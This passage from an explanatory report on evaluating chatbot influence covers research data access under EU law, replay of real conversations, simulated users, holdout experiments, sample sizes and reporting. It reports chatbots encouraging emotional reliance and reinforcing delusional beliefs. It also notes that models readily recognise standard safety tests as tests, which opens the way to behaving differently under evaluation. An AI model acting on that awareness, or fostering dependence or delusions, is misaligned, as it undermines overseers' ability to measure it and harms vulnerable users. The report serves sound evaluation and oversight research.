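Both figures probably overstate exposure to persuasion. Someone who asks which candidates are on the ballot has used AI to learn about an election, but may get only a list of names. Researchers would need to see the conversations to find out how often the answers favour a side.

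### Who holds the conversations

A chatbot company has the full text of its users' conversations, at least for a while. It also knows which model wrote each reply, what hidden instructions the model had, and which users received an experimental version. Outsiders have almost none of this information. Anyone can reuse the definitions and prompts that Sharma and colleagues published, but only Anthropic can run them on Claude's conversations and check the result. Outsiders had just as much difficulty checking YouTube's watch-time figures from 2019.

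Users can also donate their conversations to researchers. Most log studies cover a single chat, but a year of one person's chats lets researchers follow a belief from its first appearance. Researchers can then ask the person what happened outside the chat, such as whether they sent the message, stopped taking their medication or had been unwell before. Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval from donated logs.

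But people who donate their chat logs are unlikely to be typical users. The people whose logs went into DelusionEval had all reported harm, so their logs can show how harmful conversations develop but not how common they are. People can also delete embarrassing chats before donating, and those who still believe what a chatbot told them may see no reason to take part. The YouTube browsing panels had a similar problem.

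### Access under European law

The European Union has a law that can force companies to share data with researchers. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has formally designated them. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of access:

- Researchers who are independent of commercial interests can get data that is already public on a service, including researchers at non-profit organizations.
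- "Vetted" researchers can apply for data that isn't public. They must belong to a research institution, protect the data, publish their results free of charge, and study risks to society in the EU, such as harm to elections or mental health.

Public data helped researchers study YouTube, where anyone can see videos and comments. It is of little use for studying chatbots because most conversations are private, so researchers need the second kind of access.

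A vetted researcher applies to a national regulator, which has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or explain why it won't. The regulator can extend that deadline. The company can ask for changes, for example if the data doesn't exist, but it can't refuse on commercial grounds alone. The researcher may have to analyse the data inside a secure system without taking a copy.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, its first designation of a chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. As of late 2026, outside researchers still can't use the law to get ChatGPT's conversations. A researcher who applies in the first week of January might wait until late April for the regulator's decision, and longer for the data.

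Researchers might also find that the law doesn't cover what they want to study. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and designated it as a search engine. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the decision covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that holds conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are more hopeful because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include ordinary chat. If Stan is right, researchers could study how ChatGPT chooses its news sources but not how it responds to someone who thinks the neighbours are spying on them, since that conversation may never involve a web search.

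*Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that the law never defines "data", which lets companies favour anonymous totals and ready-made datasets. Under that interpretation, a company could satisfy the law with a table showing that 0.07% of users had signs of psychosis or mania, but nobody could check whether the classifier was right without reading a sample of the conversations.

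Researchers have little experience with the system so far. They could apply from 29 October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no applicant had obtained data at that point. By September, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to investigate Google's AI search summaries, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, so at least one application seems to have succeeded over the summer.

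Britain is further behind. An expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers there still face significant barriers to getting social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

Even with full access to the logs, researchers would still face the problem of lonely users and their AI friends, because Article 40 lets them request records but not assign people to different versions of a chatbot. Companies run such experiments when they test new versions. A vetted researcher could request the results, which might be more useful than millions of ordinary conversations, but would first have to know that the experiment existed.

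## How to design an evaluation of chatbot influence

Studies of YouTube often disagreed because they addressed different questions, and the same could easily happen with studies of chatbots. An evaluation should therefore begin with a one-sentence statement of its estimand, the quantity to be estimated. This statement has to name the model version and interface, the users, the comparison, the outcome, and how long after use the researchers measure it.

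### Writing the question down

"Does the chatbot radicalize people?" is a bad question because researchers could claim that almost any study answers it. A better question is "Among US adults who used the phone app every week in February, how much does using the 3 March version of the model for eight weeks, instead of the previous version, change average agreement that political violence is sometimes justified, measured one week after the eight weeks end?"

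| Part | Bad version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Model and interface | "The chatbot" | The 3 March version, in the phone app |
| Users | "People" | US adults who used the app every week in February |
| Comparison | None | The same app with the previous version |
| Outcome | "Radicalize" | Agreement that political violence is sometimes justified, from 0 to 100 |
| Time | None | Eight weeks of use, with a survey one week later |

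The repaired question still doesn't cover people who stop using the app halfway through the study or switch to a rival. *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2025) explains how designers of clinical trials decide in advance how to treat such interruptions. The simplest rule is to keep everyone in their original group for the analysis. If the new version annoys people with strong opinions and they leave, dropping them from the analysis would make the remaining users look more moderate.

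*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a similar fill-in sentence for reporting results, which also has blanks for the margin of error and the limits of the finding. A claim that doesn't fit the sentence probably goes beyond what the study found.

Choosing what to compare the chatbot with needs the most thought. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that the comparison doesn't have to be life without a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Researchers randomly assigned each person a version that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a summary of their questionnaire answers, or one with no personal information. This design can show what memory adds, but not whether the chatbot's advice is better than a friend's.

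A group without any chatbot is also hard to maintain, because participants can open a rival chatbot in another tab. If 30% of them do so, and the rival affects them as much as the chatbot being studied would, a true effect of 2 points will look like 1.4, and the study will need about twice as many people to detect it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had experience with trials of how AI affects human performance. Some suggested ending the trial with an "amnesty", in which participants can admit to cheating without losing their payment or facing any other penalty.

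### Replaying real conversations

Replay adapts the method of the counterfactual bots, with which Hosseinmardi and colleagues copied real YouTube histories and then changed what happened next. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take a random sample of conversations from users who have agreed to this use, and keep only the opening turns, up to one of the user's messages.
2. They send each opening to the deployed model, an earlier model and a neutral baseline, such as the deployed model with instructions to describe the main views fairly and not take sides.
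3. Graders who don't know which model wrote which reply mark the replies for behaviours such as endorsing a false belief.

A report should compare the deployed model with both the earlier model and the neutral baseline. Suppose the deployed model endorses a false belief in 4% of its replies, the earlier model in 6% and the baseline in 1%. The company could say that its chatbot does this a third less often than before, and a critic could say that it does so at four times the rate that the baseline shows is achievable.

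All three models respond to the same words from the same people, so a consistent difference between their replies must come from the models or their instructions. To measure chance variation, the researchers should run the deployed model twice on every opening, as Chandio and colleagues did with identical puppets. They should also compare these replies with those the model gave in the actual product. If the rates differ, something about the test is unrealistic.

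*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of a form of replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers had a new model write the next reply in conversations with an older one, used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave, and checked the predictions against real use after release. For types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Replay was also harder to recognize as a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, a model classified at least 98.9% of examples from standard tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

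The predictions were worse for the two categories closest to influence. The table gives the number of replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour | Replay's prediction | Actual rate | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |

In both cases, predicting no change would have been slightly more accurate. Emotional reliance may develop as the user and the chatbot respond to each other, which a single new reply can't reproduce. But early experiments with more turns didn't noticeably improve the predictions, and Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test and the real product. Two categories are too few to tell which explanation is right.

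Outside researchers can also use replay. When the OpenAI team started from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, its predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions are accurate enough to show roughly which problems are common, but not to detect a small improvement between two versions.

### Why later turns need a person

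Replaying a recorded conversation with a chatbot becomes unreliable after the first new reply because, as in DelusionEval, the user's later messages were responses to the original chatbot. To continue the conversation beyond that reply, researchers need either a real person or a simulated user checked against real people.

An ordinary language model isn't a good substitute for real users unless its behavior has been checked against theirs. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, the simulated user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and changing the prompt didn't make it behave realistically. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite when it played a customer, compared with 15% of real customers' messages.

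For a study of influence, the simulated user's reactions matter more than its style. A simulated user that writes short, rude messages, as some people do, but gives in to every argument would be useless. Researchers could set aside some real conversations and check whether the simulated user changes its mind, argues back or leaves about as often as people do after similar chatbot replies.

### Holdouts in a live product

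A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the old version when a company releases a new one. The company can compare their conversations with those of users who got the new version, and survey some people in each group. It doesn't have to pay people to discuss an assigned topic, and the groups include heavy users in their natural proportion.

Companies already often release products in stages, and one researcher told Paskov and colleagues that these releases are an underused opportunity for cheap experiments. But a staged release is as good as a randomized trial only if the company picks the first users at random. If it starts with the United States or with paying customers, the first users will differ from everyone else in more than their access to the product.

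The ethical difficulty is that users may not know about the experiment. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a researcher randomly assigned 1% of a social media platform's users to a treatment without their knowledge. They had agreed only by accepting the platform's terms. Keeping users unaware has a scientific advantage, since people who know they are in a study may behave differently. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which describes an experiment on online abuse, adds that people who agree to take part may not be typical. But *Outer Limits* (2026) points out that experiments on live platforms can affect people who never consented, including people outside the sample.

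These arguments show that asking for consent has a cost, but not that a company is entitled to skip it. Some reasonable limits for chatbots would be:

- The company compares only versions that it would be willing to give everyone. It doesn't secretly give anyone a version designed to change their politics.
- If the new version fixes a known danger, such as encouraging suicide, everyone gets it and there is no holdout.
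- Someone outside the product team monitors harm in both groups and can stop the experiment.
- Users can find out that the company runs such experiments and opt out of them. Surveys about politics or mental health require separate consent.

Opt-outs would make the sample somewhat less representative, but this seems a price worth paying when the outcome is someone's beliefs or mental health.

A holdout compares two versions, so it will show no difference if both are equally harmful. Existing users may also still be affected by the old version, much as people on X kept following activists after turning the algorithm off. The company should therefore randomize new users as well and report their results separately.

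### What the average hides

To get from groups of users to everyone, researchers can use the formula:

average effect = sum over all groups of (share of users in the group × effect on the group)

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on 90% of its users, moves 9% by 1 point and moves 1% by 5 points.

| Share of users | Effect on each (points) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.00 |
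| 9% | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.05 |
| All users | | 0.14 |

The average effect is only 0.14 points on a 100-point scale, but over a third of it comes from 1% of the users. A chatbot that moved every user by 0.14 points would have the same average effect, but it would probably worry no one.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot argued against a universal basic income to people who supported it and in favour of it to people who opposed it. If the chatbot had moved equal numbers of people on each side by 3 points, average support would not have changed. An evaluation of this kind of chatbot has to measure movement towards the side it argued for.

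The researchers also have to define the groups by something they know before the trial, such as age or how much each person already used the chatbot. They can't identify the 1% by looking for people whose answers changed the most, because some answers change a lot by chance.

### How many people a study needs

The required sample depends on how much people's opinions vary and how small an effect the study is meant to detect. By convention, researchers use a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means that a real effect of the chosen size would produce a significant result 80% of the time. For two equal groups, the formula is:

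people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If the standard deviation is 25 points, detecting an effect of 2 points takes about 2,450 people per group. Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the required sample.

For a harm that either happens to someone or doesn't, the formula uses the two rates, p₁ and p₂:

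people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Goal | People needed |
|---|---|
| Detect an effect of 5 points | 390 per group |
| Detect an effect of 2 points | 2,450 per group |
| Detect an effect of 0.14 points | 500,000 per group |
| Detect a harm doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 per group |
| Have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 in total |

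Even with 235,000 people per group, researchers would expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. Only a company, or a researcher working with one, is likely to run a trial this large.

The last row comes from solving 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.95 for n. By the same calculation, if a study of 30,000 users finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or 80,000 people on a service with 800 million users. Seeing one case wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused it, and reviewers can easily overlook a single case. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out only new kinds that occurred more than about 3 times in 100,000.

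Researchers can reduce some of these sample sizes by asking for each person's opinion before the trial and adjusting for it. If that opinion has a correlation of 0.8 with the opinion afterwards, the adjustment cuts the 2,450 to about 880. Researchers can also recruit more of the kinds of users who matter most. Detecting a 5-point effect on the 1% in the example takes 390 of those users per group, and an ordinary sample would need 39,000 people per group to include that many. If researchers recruit those users directly, they have to weight them back to 1% when they calculate the average.

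Dropout and a stricter significance level would each increase the number of people needed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, and only 439 answered again about a year later. At that rate, a study would have to start with about 6,600 people per group to end with 2,450. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the 2,450 to about 4,160, but they allow a looser level for large studies with a published plan.

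Existing trials vary greatly in how small an effect they can detect. Velez and colleagues assigned 1,422 people to a chatbot with a hidden slant and 1,106 to a control group. Without any adjustment, a trial of that size could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.11 standard deviations, or 2.8 points if the standard deviation were 25. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. Those trials measured task performance rather than opinions, but an opinion study of that size could reliably detect only effects of about 13 points or larger, and 13 points is roughly the effect of a chatbot that openly tries to persuade people.

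### What to report

A report should give every rate both per message and per person over a stated period. For example, if each user received 50 replies a week, OpenAI's figure of 32.1 replies per 100,000 for emotional reliance could mean that 1.6% of users received such a reply each week, or far fewer if a few people received most of them.

Researchers should report results for heavy users separately, even if the estimate is imprecise. They should define heavy use by how much people used chatbots before the trial, because use during the trial may be one of its effects. They should also report how many people dropped out of each group and ask both groups the same questions about harm. If more people leave one group, that may be a sign that something is wrong.

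A report on a test with simulated users should show how the result changes with the persona and the grader. One practical way to do this is to repeat the test with several personas and graders and publish the full range of results.

Researchers often leave out dates and exact model versions, though both are easy to provide. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies of generative AI published over a year and found that only seven identified a model version precisely. Iacono chose the studies by hand, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. A chatbot study should also report the interface, the hidden instructions if the researchers know them, and whether memory was on.

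Finally, a report should state the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of AI hotel recommendations, lists this for every factor it tested, including 2.26 percentage points for guest ratings. A null result for ratings can then be reported as "we would probably have noticed an effect of 2.26 points or more", which is much harder to misquote than "we found no effect".

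### Will the model still be in use?

An obvious objection is that the model will be obsolete before the study is finished. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, described an eight-week trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and a team of four had spent over a year on the project. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. In Iacono's sample, the newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared.

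The objection is strong against using a long trial to decide whether to release a particular model, but weaker against running such trials at all, because some findings remain useful after the model is replaced. How quickly persuasion fades and which users are most easily influenced depend partly on people, who change more slowly than chatbots. Short experiments can also fit into a model's release schedule. Google DeepMind had already published some results from the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues in its reports on Gemini 3 Pro, the model tested in those experiments.

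METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that companies can run on every model. This would work well if the quick tests predicted the trial results, but they may not. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, for example, the number of manipulative replies did not predict well how much people's views changed. Researchers would need trials of several models to learn which quick tests can be trusted.

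A reasonable schedule would be:

| When | What to run | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Days before release | Replay, and simulated users with several personas and graders | Whether replies have become worse than the current version's |
| One or two weeks before release | Single conversations with a few thousand consenting adults | A change of about 2 points or more in how persuasive the model is |
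| At release | A random holdout, with separate groups of new and existing users | The new version's effect in ordinary use |
| One to six months after release | Surveys of both groups, and a comparison of replay's predictions with real conversations | Slower effects, and how far to trust replay next time |
| Twice a year | A longer trial with volunteers, including a neutral chatbot | The effect of the chatbot itself, instead of the latest change to it |

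The company should decide before seeing the results what would make it delay the release or withdraw the model. It also needs to keep old versions available until the longer trials end. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that models sometimes changed without notice in the middle of a study, so participants in the same group could use different versions.

Under this schedule, much of the evidence arrives after release, which is acceptable only if the company can still withdraw or correct the model. Once the company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep running a copy, so the company can't undo the release if it finds evidence of harm six months later. It should therefore run the holdout first, in a product it controls, and keep the weights private until it has the results.
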